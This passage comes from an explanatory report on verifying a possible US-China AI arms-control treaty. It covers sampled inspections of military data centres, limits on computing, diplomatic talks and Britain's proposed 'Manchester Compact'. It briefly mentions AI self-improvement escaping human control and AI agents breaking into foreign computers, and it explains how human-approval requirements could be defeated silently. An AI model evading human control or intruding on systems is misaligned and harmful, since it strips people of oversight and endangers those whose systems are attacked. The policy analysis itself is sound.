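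6. The army logs off its users, covers the screens and removes its papers. Inspectors leave their phones outside and bring only equipment that both sides have checked.
7. The team counts the servers, each of which holds eight chips, and finds 375 where the register lists 250. It also opens a random sample of the declared servers to check that the devices limiting their connections are still in place.
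8. The team reports the number of servers, any serial numbers missing from the register and the condition of the limiting devices. It never reads a document, a user's request or the model itself.

Random sampling protects secrets because most of the equipment stays closed. If the army had removed the limiting devices from 25 of the 250 declared servers, inspectors who opened 20 at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one altered server. Opening 50 would raise the chance to 99.7%.

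The 125 extra servers violate the treaty whatever the army used them for. But the inspectors cannot tell whether the servers trained a powerful new model or translated intercepted messages. To find out, they would need logs that the army would probably refuse to share. The visit also showed foreigners the hall's layout and how much computing power the army has there.

The council might not have approved this inspection if the host had been the United States or China. Those two countries would be its only initial members, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Blocking is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. Even so, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

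Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That would discourage countries from blocking inspections, but the Iraqi case shows why it could also lead to a serious mistake if a country refused for other reasons.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Many experts doubt that governments will get this far. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two theories of arms control support that forecast, because a data centre with military users combines the problems that have defeated earlier agreements.

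Baker and colleagues reply that a crisis can change what governments will accept. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, the superpowers cooperated on nuclear risks they had previously been unable to manage. Vaynman argues in a later book that rivals sometimes accept intensive inspections when domestic political change makes the other side's future behaviour less certain. These arguments show that a treaty is possible, but a crisis could just as easily make countries more secretive.

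A more specific problem is that technical progress would weaken any fixed limit on computing. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what had required 27 times as much computing at the start. The treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its limits or stop the progress. The draft tries to do both, and would ban research that makes general models much more capable or cheaper to train. This ban may be the hardest part to verify, because research leaves few physical traces.

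The draft also assumes that running an existing model is much less dangerous than training a new one. That was reasonable for the models of August 2025, which, according to the draft, did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research substantially. The assumption is much weaker now, given the warning from Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026 that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

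If existing models can do much of the research, inspectors will also have to monitor what those models do in everyday use. According to the draft's commentary, this is much harder than detecting training. It would also be much more intrusive at a military site, because the models' everyday use there is secret.

Some critics worry more about who would control verification than about whether it would work. A state that tracks every large computer and interviews researchers could use the same powers against its opponents. Baker and colleagues recommend restricting the checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The draft accepts the risk but argues that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. That argument depends on how likely superintelligence is, so it will not persuade people who think the danger is remote.

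Countries could make an agreement easier by separating their military computers from civilian ones, as the superpowers eventually separated missiles from space rockets. An army might run trained models in small buildings whose slow connections made large training runs impractical, while civilian inspectors monitored the big data centres. Inspectors would then have less reason to enter military sites. But armies would lose the flexibility of shared data centres, and the separate buildings would be easier targets in a war.

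### Where official proposals stand

Talks between the United States and China have not reached the stage of limits or inspections. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, officials planned a September meeting that was to be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials had met in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. The September meeting took place around the time of Xi's visit to Washington, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

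During that visit, the two leaders agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular AI dialogue. The channel could help if AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other and the first country's government needed to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that much depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The channel would not help either government check whether the other had a secret project.

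Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

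Unlike the EU act and the Council of Europe convention, the Shenzhen agreement applies directly to military AI, but it would be extremely hard to verify. A system that asks an officer for approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software change can remove the requirement in seconds. A government could also meet the terms as Bessent described them by having one person approve a long list of targets that nobody had time to examine. Bessent mentioned no means of checking compliance and said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries.

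Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, will sign at its November 2027 summit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
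- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It has also offered its expertise to other countries, which would be useful because few governments can test advanced models themselves. Its American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

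American support for the compact is uncertain. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The compact's stated aims do not mention armed forces. Independent experts might be able to inspect a company's public model, but Britain has not said whether those experts could examine a version built for an army, or whether one government could check another's claims.
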